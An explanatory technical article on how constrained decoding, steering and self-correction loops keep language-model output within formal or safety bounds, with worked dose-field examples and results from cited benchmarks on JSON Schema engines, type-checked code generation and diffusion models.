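# Constraints and correction loops for keeping language-model output within safe bounds: how they work and how reliable they are

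## What it means to keep a model's output within bounds

A large language model is a program that continues text. Firms increasingly connect these models to other software. For example, a model may read a clinic note and fill in a form, or turn a request into a calendar entry, and another program acts on the result before any person has read it. Training makes good output likely but not certain, so engineers add controls that operate while the model is running. Some restrict what the model can produce, while others check its output and correct it, sometimes over many rounds.

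Every constraint or correction loop needs a bound, which is a condition the output must meet. A bound can be as precise as a number range or as vague as "not harmful". An output can meet its bound and still be wrong. For example, a form field for a drug dose that accepts only whole numbers of milligrams from 0 to 50 would reject an entry of 500 but accept 50, even if 50 were ten times the right dose.

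### How a model writes

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Generation stops when the software draws a special end token. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe this as a chain of decisions, in which the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the model is the rule that gives each action its probability.

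A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model computes a raw score z_i for each token i, and the probability of drawing that token is exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). A low T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same input should always give the same output.

Suppose the model has written "5" in the dose field and now assigns invented probabilities of 0.70 to ending the number there, 0.25 to adding "0" and 0.05 to adding another "5". Sampling will produce 50, which is within bounds, one time in four, and 55, which is out of bounds, one time in twenty. If the right dose was 5 mg, a range check will catch the 55 but miss the 50, which is five times as likely.

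A language model uses a stack of layers to turn incoming text into output probabilities. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token position, and these lists are called the model's hidden states, or activations. Users don't see them, but they are useful for control because a simple classifier can often use them to predict what kind of text the model is reading or about to write.

### Where a control can act

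A control can act on the token probabilities. In constrained decoding, software sets the probability of any token that cannot lead to a permitted output to zero before sampling. After the "5" in the dose field, this removes every digit except 0, so 55 can no longer occur. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, which raises the chance of a 0 from 0.25 to about 0.26. Constrained decoding uses no information about which of the valid numbers is right.

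Another method, steering, changes a model's hidden states during generation in order to change its output. The simplest way is to add a vector v that points towards a desired quality, so that an activation a becomes a + λv, where λ sets the strength. In their survey *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) warn that steering too strongly makes the text less coherent.

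A control can also be applied after the text is finished. A checker examines the output, such as "500 mg", and accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model may receive its draft back, with or without a reason, and write another.

Masking and steering restrict a model's output, while checking and rewriting correct it, but the two categories overlap. For each new token, the steering algorithm of Chen and colleagues computes the hidden state and tests whether it lies inside a learned safe region. If the state lies outside, the algorithm makes roughly the smallest change that brings it back. It therefore restricts what the model can produce by running a correction loop once per token.

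Retraining a model or editing its weights is not a constraint or a correction loop, because it changes the model before anyone uses it. Prompt instructions don't count either. Writing "between 0 and 50 mg" into the prompt makes a compliant answer more likely but doesn't rule out other answers.

### Two borrowed terms

A constraint surface is the boundary between permitted and forbidden outputs, or between permitted and forbidden internal states. For the dose field, it runs between 50 and 51, and just below 0. The term comes up in work on learned safety constraints, where the boundary is harder to picture. Chen and colleagues train a set of linear inequalities on features of the hidden state. Each inequality divides the space of possible states with a flat wall, and the states that satisfy all of them form a polytope, a many-sided region that counts as safe. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning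 for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) uses "constraint surfaces" as a description of these walls, not as the name of a method, and also tests cone-shaped ones.

"Stability loop" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means any procedure that measures an output and uses the result to correct it. Researchers usually call such procedures self-refinement, self-correction or closed-loop control. Informal proposals with similar names also circulate online. One, presented as a way to achieve safety through recursive self-consistency, describes trials on adversarial prompts but reports no controlled test.

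The rest of the vocabulary comes from control engineering. The state of a system is the information needed now to predict what it will do next. For a model in mid-sentence, that can be the text so far or the activations; for a revision loop, it is the current draft. Feedback means measuring the state or the output and using the measurement to choose the next correction, as a thermostat does. A prompt is feedforward, because it acts on the input and measures nothing afterwards. A fixed point is a state that the procedure leaves unchanged, such as a draft that the model returns without edits in a revision loop. Stability means that the system returns to where it was after a small disturbance.

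Engineers use equations to prove that aircraft and power grids are stable. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys language models that help run physical systems, and concludes that the models have no stability properties of their own and that the lack of formal proofs is the field's central open problem. Du and Chan favour having the model adjust goals slowly while a conventional controller with proven properties runs the fast loop and a safety filter screens the model's proposals. Similarly, an infusion pump that cannot deliver more than 50 mg would stay within that limit whatever the model writes, but it could still deliver 50 mg to a patient who needs 5 mg.

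### A loop can settle on a wrong answer

For text, "stable" usually means only that successive drafts stop changing, which is a weaker condition and easier to observe. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* They had GPT-5.5 revise each of 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times, feeding every revision back in. For each round they computed the edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one draft into the next, as a share of the longer draft's length. They counted a draft as settled once two revisions in a row had each changed less than 2% of the text and changed the word count by less than 3%.

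All 50 settled, after an average of 1.4 rounds at temperature 0 and 2.4 at the default temperature. The edits shrank exponentially toward a floor c, following Δ_t ≈ A·e^(−kt) + c. At the default temperature, k was 0.92 and c was 0.7% of the text, so the part of the edits above the floor shrank by about 60% each round.

One round without changes is weak evidence that a correction loop has finished. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back word for word unchanged in at least one round, but only 56% did in the tenth. A text can evidently stay the same in one round and change in the next, because the model samples its output randomly. Even at temperature 0, where all 50 abstracts came back unchanged at least once, four changed again in the last round, which could not happen if the procedure were truly deterministic.

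*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) contains a simple theory of this pattern. Each revision multiplies the distance to some resting text by a factor below 1, and sampling adds a little noise, so the edits shrink exponentially until only the noise remains. But the theory assumes this shrinking, and a single series of ever smaller edits does not prove it. Showing that the loop leads to the same text from any starting point would require running it from different drafts and seeing them approach each other. A dose loop that stays at 5 when started at 5, and at 50 when started at 50, would look stable in each run even though the two runs never converge.

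A loop can also settle into repeating several texts rather than just one. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased a passage 15 times in succession and ended up cycling through a small set of versions.

These measurements don't show whether the text is good. Wu and colleagues recognized this and had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare drafts of ten of the abstracts. It picked the tenth revision every time. That is mildly encouraging for polishing abstracts, though it rests on ten cases and one model's judgments. It provides no evidence about whether revision corrects doses. If a model wrongly writes a dose of 50 and repeats it each time someone asks it to check, the loop has reached a fixed point without correcting the error.

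A model's output can stabilise under repeated correction without being right or safe. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on multiple-choice questions, models kept their correct answers over repeated rounds of self-correction but also corrected very few of their wrong ones. In free text, they could recover from an early mistake but could also drift away from a correct answer. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model reached its best scores on social bias and on resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) in the first of five rounds, and held them. The paper refers to "convergence guarantees", but steady scores over five rounds don't establish a guarantee, or show that the scores are good.

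*CyberCorrect* (2026), which treats self-correction as a control system, uses the word "instability" for a plain retry loop whose accuracy fell after the first round. This is confusing because a loop can lose accuracy and still settle. If it turns right answers into wrong ones and then leaves them alone, it is stable in the sense that its output has stopped changing.

### How a bound can be checked

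A mask or a loop can only work against violations that can be detected, and bounds differ greatly in how easy their violations are to detect.

Software can check some bounds exactly. Only 51 strings, "0" to "50", satisfy the dose range, so software can compare an output with each of them. A grammar for JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs, permits infinitely many strings, but a parser can still determine whether any given string is valid. Software can often apply such bounds before the text is complete. After "5", for example, the only digit that can follow within the dose range is "0".

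Other bounds need a program that examines or runs the output. For computer code, the program may be a type checker, which confirms that each value is of the right kind, or a set of tests that execute the code. For the dose, it could be a script that looks up the patient's weight and multiplies it by the milligrams per kilogram on the label. The result is reliable only for what the program tests. A script that doesn't check kidney function will pass a dose that failing kidneys cannot clear.

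No such program exists for harmfulness, so a human reviewer or a trained classifier has to check for it, and both make mistakes. The polytope of Chen and colleagues classified 84% to 91% of test examples correctly, depending on the language model. Uehara and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm and reached roughly 95% to 99% accuracy on a 9-billion-parameter model. On a smaller model, the same method's accuracy ranged from 94% for drug-related content down to 69% for misinformation. All of their figures come from test examples that resemble the training data, and they left deliberate attacks for later work.

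Nosrati and colleagues write that control with "enforceable hard constraints and verifiable guarantees" remains largely unrealised. That seems right for bounds that need a fallible judge, but far too pessimistic for a number range, where a correct mask guarantees that a completed entry lies between 0 and 50. A mathematical guarantee about a learned region applies to the region as the classifier drew it, including any errors in where the boundary lies.

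### Enforcement, meaning and cost

Judging a control means finding out whether it enforces the bound, whether the bound captures what people mean by safe, and what downsides the control has. A control can do well on one of these and badly on another, yet people often treat enforcement figures as evidence of safety.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts from documents into a prescribed JSON format. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, scored 99.3% for valid format and 79.8% for exactly correct values. The benchmark comes from a vendor, JigsawStack, and its marking is strict. For example, "United States" counts as wrong where the answer key has "American". But partial credit for overlapping words raises the score only to 86.9%, so strict marking probably does not explain the whole gap between the format and value scores.

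*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a closer parallel to the dose field. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for the right format, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. When Ray enforced the same format by constrained decoding, every entry was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Every failure included a wrong duration. In one, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a well-formed entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

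Ray found that enforcement added 0.06 seconds per entry and lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. A team that measured only speed and validity would have missed the drop in accuracy. Ray suggests that larger models have more capacity to spare for formatting, and a test of one small model on one calendar task can't show how general the loss is.

A bound can also be too tight. Lowering the dose field's limit to 10 mg would block the mistaken entry of 50 mg, but it would also block every correct entry of 20 mg. Similarly, a stricter threshold on a harm classifier blocks more harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. A looser threshold lets more harmful text through, and as long as the classifier's scores for harmful and harmless text overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

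## Enforcing a formal rule by masking tokens

When software can check a bound exactly, constrained decoding can enforce it as the model writes. Programmers use the technique mostly for text that another program will read, such as JSON, source code and requests to web services. It requires a formal statement of the bound and access to the model's next-token probabilities, but no retraining or special prompt.

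### The algorithm

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the general procedure, which runs once per token:

1. For each token in the vocabulary, test whether the text so far plus that token could still grow into an output that meets the bound.
2. Write the results as a token mask, a list with a 1 for every allowed token and a 0 for every forbidden one.
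3. Multiply the model's probability for each token, p_i, by its mask entry, m_i. Forbidden tokens now have probability zero.
4. Renormalise, which means dividing by the total that remains. The probability of token i becomes m_i·p_i / Σ_j m_j·p_j.
5. Sample a token, append it to the text and start again.

The end token goes through the same test and passes only if the text already meets the bound.

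Suppose the model has just written the name of the dose field, which accepts whole numbers from 0 to 50, and assigns the next token probabilities of 0.40 for "5", 0.30 for "about", 0.20 for "20" and 0.10 for "90". No permitted entry starts with "about" or "90", so the mask removes both. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives "5" a probability of 0.67 and "20" a probability of 0.33.

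If the software draws "5", the next mask blocks "1" but allows "0". As in the earlier example, the number then becomes 50 with probability 0.26 and otherwise ends at 5. Overall, the form receives 5 about 49% of the time, 20 about 33% and 50 about 18%. It never receives 90, at any temperature.

### Completability, soundness and completeness

Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, give the test in step 1 a precise form. A text ω is completable with respect to a rule Φ if some continuation ω′ makes the whole text satisfy the rule:

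completable(ω, Φ) = there exists ω′ such that Φ(ωω′) is true.

The continuation can be empty, so "9" is completable in the dose field because 9 is already a valid entry. "90" is not completable.

Nagy and colleagues call the program that runs this test a monitor. A monitor is sound if every text it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable text. For the dose field, a monitor that accepts any string of digits is complete but unsound, because it lets the model write "90", which can't be extended into a valid entry. A monitor that accepts only single digits is sound but incomplete, because it blocks valid doses such as 20. Readers can't tell from the output when an incomplete monitor has blocked a valid answer.

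The terms "sound" and "complete" also apply to the decoding procedure as a whole. It is sound if every output it returns satisfies the rule, and complete if every output that satisfies the rule has some chance of being returned. The procedure can be sound even if the monitor is not. If the software checks the finished text against Φ and discards failures, everything it returns is valid, however bad the monitor was. But it may return nothing, so soundness does not guarantee that the user gets a valid output.

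Completeness depends on how the software picks tokens. Many systems sample only from the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p (top-p sampling). Nagy and colleagues prove that, with either method, masking with a complete monitor preserves every valid output that unconstrained generation could have produced, and that each remains at least as probable. The proof does not extend to some strategies, such as deterministic beam search, which keeps a few high-scoring drafts and drops the rest. Removing a draft that cannot become valid makes room for another, so the search can end on a different valid answer from the one it would have found without the mask.

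### From a rule to a mask

Software can't try out every continuation of every token. It needs a compact description of the rule that shows at once what may follow, and for simple rules that description is a finite automaton. In the definition that Dang and Ermon (2026) use in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, an automaton has a set of states, an alphabet, a starting state, a set of accepting states and a transition function, which gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string can lead from the starting state to an accepting one. The dose field needs four states:

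| Read so far | Digits allowed next | May the number end here? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 9 | No |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0 to 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, 6, 7, 8, 9, or any permitted two-digit number | None | Yes |

The software tests the token "20" one character at a time. The "2" leads to the second state and the "0" leads from there to the fourth, so the token passes. For "90", the "9" leads to the fourth state, which allows no further digit, so the token fails. Because there are few states, software can work out the allowed tokens for each one before generation starts and then look up the mask.

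Programmers usually write such rules as regular expressions, which are short patterns. The pattern [0-9]|[1-4][0-9]|50 describes exactly the 51 permitted doses, and every regular expression in this basic sense has an equivalent finite automaton. Maninger and colleagues use software to turn a web service's published specification into regular expressions for the addresses, request methods and arguments that the service accepts. They tested these constraints on 395 tasks for services such as Slack and Google Calendar, and on requests taken from real code. Illegal addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero, and the share of fully correct requests rose.

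Finite automata can't handle unlimited nesting. A JSON object can contain a list that contains another object, to any depth, and each opening bracket needs a matching closing one. An automaton with a fixed number of states can't keep track of arbitrarily many open brackets. A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and accepts a closing bracket only if it matches the top one, which it then removes. Pushdown automata recognise the languages that context-free grammars describe, and these cover the syntax of JSON and most of the syntax of programming languages.

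Tokens cause a further difficulty because their boundaries don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. A single token may hold the last digit of a number and the bracket that closes the object, and the software must process both. A symbol can also be unfinished when a token ends. In Nagy and colleagues' example, "1+2", the "2" may be a complete number, as in "1+2+", or the beginning of a longer one, as in "1+21". The software has to allow for both readings until it sees the next character. If it assumed that the number was finished, it would block "1+21", which would make the monitor incomplete.

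The same characters can also be split into tokens in different ways. "50" may be one token or a "5" followed by a "0", and a mask that checks only characters allows both, even if one of them rarely appeared in training. The output stays within the bound either way, but the split can affect what the model writes.

### How well the engines cover real rules

Most developers state their rule in JSON Schema, a language for describing which fields a JSON text must have and what each may contain. A program called an engine then translates the schema into masks. The guarantee holds only if this translation is correct. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested the translation on about 9,600 schemas, most from public code repositories. It compared four open-source engines (Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and the grammar module of llama.cpp) with the structured-output services of OpenAI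 and Google's Gemini.

They counted how many schemas each engine accepted without an error, and how many of those it then produced a valid output for. The open-source engines all ran on the same model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each had one attempt per schema, with 40 seconds to compile it and 40 more to generate. The table shows two of the collections, one of small schemas (10 to 30 fields) and one of large ones (100 to 500 fields).

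| Engine | Small: accepted | Small: valid output | Large: accepted | Large: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's service ran on OpenAI's own model, so its row is not directly comparable with the others. Gemini accepted 8% of the small schemas and fewer than 1% of the large ones.

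Masking helped a great deal, but even the best engine produced valid output for fewer than half of the large schemas. Outlines scored badly mainly because it exceeded the time limit, and some common features, such as minimum and maximum list lengths, could take it up to ten minutes. The commercial services supported a small part of JSON Schema and refused the rest, so the schemas they accepted almost always worked. OpenAI's service produced valid output for all the large schemas it accepted and for 92% of those it accepted from a collection of medium-sized schemas.

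A single valid output doesn't prove that an engine enforces the schema, because the model may have produced valid output without enforcement. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with examples of valid and invalid JSON in 45 categories. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks a valid example and under-constrained if it allows an invalid one. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories but was under-constrained in only 1. Guidance's pattern is much better for a safety bound, because a developer notices a rejected schema at once, whereas an engine that silently ignores part of a schema appears to work.

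Speed also varied widely. On a set of schemas for function calls, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints. It took about 30 with llama.cpp's grammar module or Outlines, and Outlines needed another 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. It took only about 6 with Guidance, which fast-forwards, meaning it can insert text without running the model when the schema allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a required field name. XGrammar ran on different underlying software, where it took about 65 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 36 to 44.

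Some of the paper's authors work on Guidance, which ranked first. The measurements cover versions from January 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may well have changed. Coverage will still depend on the schema, so a team that relies on an engine should run the official test cases for the features its own schemas use.

### Rules about what code means

A grammar can ensure that a program is well formed, but not that it makes sense. "Total = 5 + colour" can be valid syntax even if "colour" holds a word, or if no such variable exists. Rules against these errors depend on what the program declared earlier, which context-free grammars can't express in general.

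Checking a partial program is also harder than checking a finished one. In TypeScript, a programming language with type checking, "1 + myString" looks like a mistake where a number is required, because it adds text to a number. But the model may be about to write "1 + myString.length", which adds two numbers. An ordinary type checker would wrongly block the half-written line, so the monitor has to consider every way the line could continue.

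ChopChop does this directly by working out the set of all programs that the current text could become, removing those that break the rule, and checking whether any remain. The set is usually infinite, but it has a finite description that refers to itself, such as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number". Nagy and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After "1+2", the software blocks "+" because that would make 2, an even number, part of the sum. It allows another "2" because the text can still become "1+221".

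For many rules, no algorithm can always decide whether a partial program has a valid completion, even when finished programs are easy to check. TypeScript's type rules are one example, and no monitor for them can be both sound and complete. Nagy and colleagues chose a complete monitor, which never blocks a well-typed program in the part of TypeScript it covers but sometimes lets the model start a program that has no well-typed completion.

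They tested it on 72 programming tasks at five temperatures, for 360 runs per model, and counted how many runs produced a program that compiled. For comparison, they ran an earlier decoder by Mündler and colleagues (2025) that only enforces TypeScript's types.

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
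| ChopChop with types | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Mündler and colleagues | 337 | 351 | 347 |

The grammar alone did worse than no constraint. It covered only part of TypeScript, so it blocked many programs that would have compiled. The decoder by Mündler and colleagues covers more of the language, and Nagy and colleagues attribute its lead to that. A rule's coverage can evidently matter more than how cleverly software enforces it. All of these models are small and dated.

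A rule can also be too loose. In another experiment, the models had to rewrite ten short formulas without changing their meaning. Constrained only by a grammar, CodeLlama-7B produced "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable". The grammar allowed any word as a name, so the sentence passed as a series of function calls. ChopChop blocked such answers by requiring that the new formula follow from the old one by a list of algebraic rewriting rules. With a prompt that clearly marked off the code, ChopChop succeeded in 38 to 45 of 50 runs, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 23 for the grammar alone.

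ChopChop's checks added 49 to 173 milliseconds per token for CodeLlama-13B, which takes 81 milliseconds to produce a token without them. Generation therefore takes roughly 1.6 to 3 times as long, though Nagy and colleagues consider this overhead very small for the assurance the checks provide.

Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, go on to errors that depend on the values a program computes. They work with C, where a program can ask for memory and receive a null pointer, meaning that none was available. Using that pointer, or dividing by zero, is undefined behaviour, for which the language promises nothing. Consider this beginning of a function, in which "num" is an input:

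int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;

The line contains both mistakes, since x may be null and num may be zero, and no later code can repair them. But it would be safe if an earlier line had returned from the function in those cases. The monitor therefore has to follow every path through the program and track what is known about each value. AGDecode translates the partial program into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a widely used automated solver, which tries to determine whether a safe completion exists.

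Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete if the solver always answers correctly. Real solvers sometimes run out of time. When that happens, the software blocks the token in conservative mode, which keeps the monitor sound but makes it incomplete. In speculative mode it lets the token through, since a later check on the longer text may settle the question.

The experiments used speculative mode, with CodeLlama-13B, 77 programming tasks and a limit of five seconds per check. Between 22% and 25% of checks timed out. Rejecting a token typically took a millisecond or two, while accepting one typically took one to two seconds, which is far too slow for checking every token in most applications. The delay depended less on the program's length than on how many ways the unfinished code could continue. After "arr[i", the "i" might be a complete variable name, the start of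 a longer one or the start of a calculation, and the solver has to consider every possibility. The check becomes simple once the statement is complete, so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the ends of statements.

The system is a promising demonstration that solvers can work inside the decoding loop, but the results don't compare the number of unsafe programs with and without the control. The evidence that it works consists of examples, such as a function in which the monitor allowed access to a list after a null-pointer check and blocked the access once the check was removed. The system also has no model of memory, so it can't rule out other memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list.

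### Models that don't write from left to right

Everything so far assumes that the model adds each new token to the end of the text. Diffusion language models instead start with a fixed number of blank positions, predict a probability for every token at every blank, fill in some of the blanks, and repeat. A word near the end can therefore appear before one near the beginning.

The usual mask fails here because the model fills several positions at once and independently. In Dang and Ermon's example of a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, so the mask allows a dot in either position, but two independent draws can produce "..". The dose field has the same problem. Suppose the model gives "5" and "2" equal chances as the first digit, and "0" and "9" equal chances as the second. Each of these digits occurs in some permitted dose, but one draw in four gives 59, which is not permitted.

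Dang and Ermon solve this exactly for rules that a finite automaton can express. Their method works backwards from the last position to compute the total probability of all valid endings from each state. It then uses those totals as weights when drawing tokens. After a first digit of "2", both endings are valid and their probabilities add up to 1. After "5", only "0" is valid, with probability 0.5. The method therefore draws "2" twice as often as "5" and then picks a valid ending, so 20, 29 and 50 each come out a third of the time and 59 never does.

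The final text is guaranteed to satisfy the rule because every step draws from complete valid texts of the available length. On a benchmark of function calls, the method raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took the most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled. The method added less than 5% to the running time.

Full grammars are harder to enforce. An earlier method by Mündler and colleagues checks whether the blanks could still hold something valid, but ignores how many blanks there are. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails. A "for" loop in C needs two semicolons between its brackets. If the model has left one blank after the opening bracket and proposes a closing bracket next, the method accepts it because it assumes one blank can stand for any number of tokens. No valid program can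 follow, so the monitor is unsound in the terms used above.

Zhang and colleagues test each proposed token by filling the remaining gaps with up to ten samples from the model's own predictions. They keep the token if a parser finds that at least one of the filled-in texts could become a valid program. The test is sound but not complete, since all ten samples may fail even when another filling would work. In a trial on texts with a known valid filling, ten samples included a valid filling 97% to 98% of the time. When five proposals in a row fail, the software uses the last filled-in text that passed and continues from there.

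On C++ tasks, 74.2% of LLaDA-8B's single attempts were syntactically correct without constraints, 86.1% with the method by Mündler and colleagues, and 90.9% with the new method. Forcing the model to write from left to right, so that an ordinary mask would work, gave 66.3%, lower than with no constraint. In one case the model repeated the same "if" statement until it reached its length limit.

Zhang and colleagues describe their results as close to 100%, but for C++ that holds only if one success in five or ten attempts is enough. In single attempts, their method reached 91% to 97% on C++ across four models, and 99% or more on JSON. Their definition of a reliable constraint also omits the length limit. Dang and Ermon object that methods that propose and reject tokens can't guarantee a valid result within a fixed number of tries. A developer who needs certainty from a diffusion model should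 therefore try to express the rule as a finite automaton.

### How it fails in use

The most common way to lose the guarantee is probably to run out of tokens. Every system limits output length, and a mask ensures only that the text could still be completed. A JSON object that stops at the limit lacks its closing bracket, and the receiving program will normally report an error. Zhang and colleagues found that this was the main reason their Java programs fell short, since Java is wordy and the limit was 256 tokens. The danger comes from software that adds the missing bracket automatically. If the output stops after "5" in the dose field, the repaired entry is 5 mg, even if the model was about to write 50. Any output that doesn't finish with the end token should count as a failure.

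Unsupported features are harder to notice. In JSON Schema, the keyword "maximum" would set the 50 mg limit. An engine that doesn't support it may reject the schema, and the developer finds out straight away. But if the engine ignores the keyword, the mask allows 500, and the output looks like a properly constrained one. A developer can catch this by running a separate validator on every finished output. The validator has to come from a different code base, or it may ignore the same keyword.

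Dead ends show up as strange or very slow output. In one program Nagy and colleagues examined, CodeLlama-7B declared a variable as constant and, seven lines later, tried to change it. A type-checking mask would block the change but not the declaration, which is legal. By then the program is already built on an approach that can't work. In such cases, models tended to fill the remaining space with blank lines and comments, or with deeply nested arithmetic that slowed the checker until time ran out. After a rejection, ChopChop steps back only one token, too few to undo a decision made several lines earlier, and AGDecode cannot step back at all. Maghera and colleagues saw almost every attempt to read through an unchecked pointer reach a dead end, because after the "*" that begins such an expression, only a pointer already known to be safe can follow.

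Finally, the prompt may call for output that the rule forbids. When the TypeScript grammar blocked the unsupported expression "new Array", models wrote "newArray", a call to a function that doesn't exist. An error in the dose field would be harder to notice. Suppose the prompt includes an instruction to write "unknown" when a note gives no dose, but the field accepts only numbers. The model might put a probability of 0.98 on "unknown" and spread the other 0.02 over digits. The mask removes "unknown" and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 50, so the form receives an invented dose that satisfies the rule, with no error message.

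The software can detect this because it computes the total probability of the allowed tokens to renormalise. That total was 0.60 in the first example and is 0.02 here. Logging the total adds almost no overhead, and a very low value is a good reason to send the entry to a person. It is better still if the rule itself permits "unknown".

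## What masking does to the content of the answer

Masking out tokens changes the probabilities of those that remain, so a rule about format can change what the answer says. This happens because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists after each token, not how likely the model is to write one.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. Without masking, it would follow A with a valid ending 1% of the time and B with a valid ending every time. The mask allows both tokens because each can lead to a valid answer. The software therefore still draws A 90% of the time, and the next mask forces a valid ending to which the model assigned a very low probability.

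Suppose the software uses no mask and throws away invalid answers instead. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 start with A, but only 9 of those are valid. The other 100 start with B, and all of them are valid. Of the 109 valid answers, 9 therefore start with A, or 8.3%.

| Answer | No constraint | Masking | Invalid drafts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, starts with A | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Valid, starts with B | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
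| Invalid | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, or the true conditional distribution. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) defines it formally. If p(y) is the model's probability of writing the whole text y, the true conditional gives each valid text the probability p(y)/Z_valid, where Z_valid is the total probability of all valid texts, here 0.109. Masking instead divides p(y) by the product of the total probability of the tokens the mask allows at each step, which varies between texts. That product is 1 × 0.01 for the A answer and 1 × 1 for the B answer. Masking therefore favours texts that the model would have been unlikely to finish correctly.

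This can happen even when the model assigns every string the same probability. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the strings are five binary digits long, and the grammar requires that a string starting with 0 contain only zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Each should appear one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time. Lowering the temperature doesn't fix the problem. In the first example, the software would choose A every time at temperature 0.

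Whether the distortion does any harm depends on why the model's endings were invalid. Suppose A is "5" in the dose field and B is "20". If the model nearly always continues "5" to "500", masking will produce 5 or 50, which had little probability under the model, and the true conditional rightly favors 20. But if the model nearly always writes "5 mg", only the unit is wrong. Masking then keeps the model's most likely dose, whereas the true conditional mostly gives 20, because the model happens to write that number without a unit. The true conditional is more faithful to the model's distribution, but it isn't always more likely to give the right answer.

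### Remedies and their cost

An exact correction also requires, for each token, the probability that the model would produce a valid text if it continued from there without a mask. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this "expected future grammaticality". Multiplying each token's probability by it gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which restores A's share of 8.3%. An ordinary mask in effect treats expected future grammaticality as 1 whenever it is above zero.

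Computing these numbers means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical for models that write from left to right. The diffusion method of Dang and Ermon can do a similar calculation because, within a step, the model's predictions for different positions don't depend on each other. This doesn't work for a left-to-right model, where every prediction depends on the exact text before it.

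Discarding invalid drafts, known as rejection sampling, gives the exact distribution without any of these calculations. It takes an average of about 9 drafts (1/0.109) to get a valid answer in the example, and would take a million if only one draft in a million were valid.

Grammar-aligned decoding tries to learn the missing probabilities from samples. Its best-known algorithm, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), starts by assuming that every permitted token leads to a valid text. When a sample reveals invalid continuations, the algorithm subtracts their probability from its estimates for the tokens that led there. In the example, one sample that goes through A lowers A's estimate from 1 to 0.01. Real texts have far more branches, and the algorithm corrects only for those it has explored. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) say in *CRANE* that such methods take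 a lot of computation because they need many samples per prompt.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) offers a compromise between ordinary masking and ASAp. When the model proposes an invalid token, ordinary masking goes back to just before the error, and ASAp goes back to the beginning. The paper's method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token the model was uncertain about. Going back further generally brings the output closer to the true conditional distribution but takes more time.

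Sequential Monte Carlo generates many drafts in parallel. After each token, it weights every draft by the share of probability that survived the mask, then copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. With 1,000 drafts, about 900 would start with A and each have a weight of 0.01 after the next step, while about 100 would start with B and each have a weight of 1. The weights add up to about 9 for A and 100 for B, which is the right ratio. The method needs enough drafts to work well, because with only ten there is a 35% chance that none starts with B, and reweighting can't add one.

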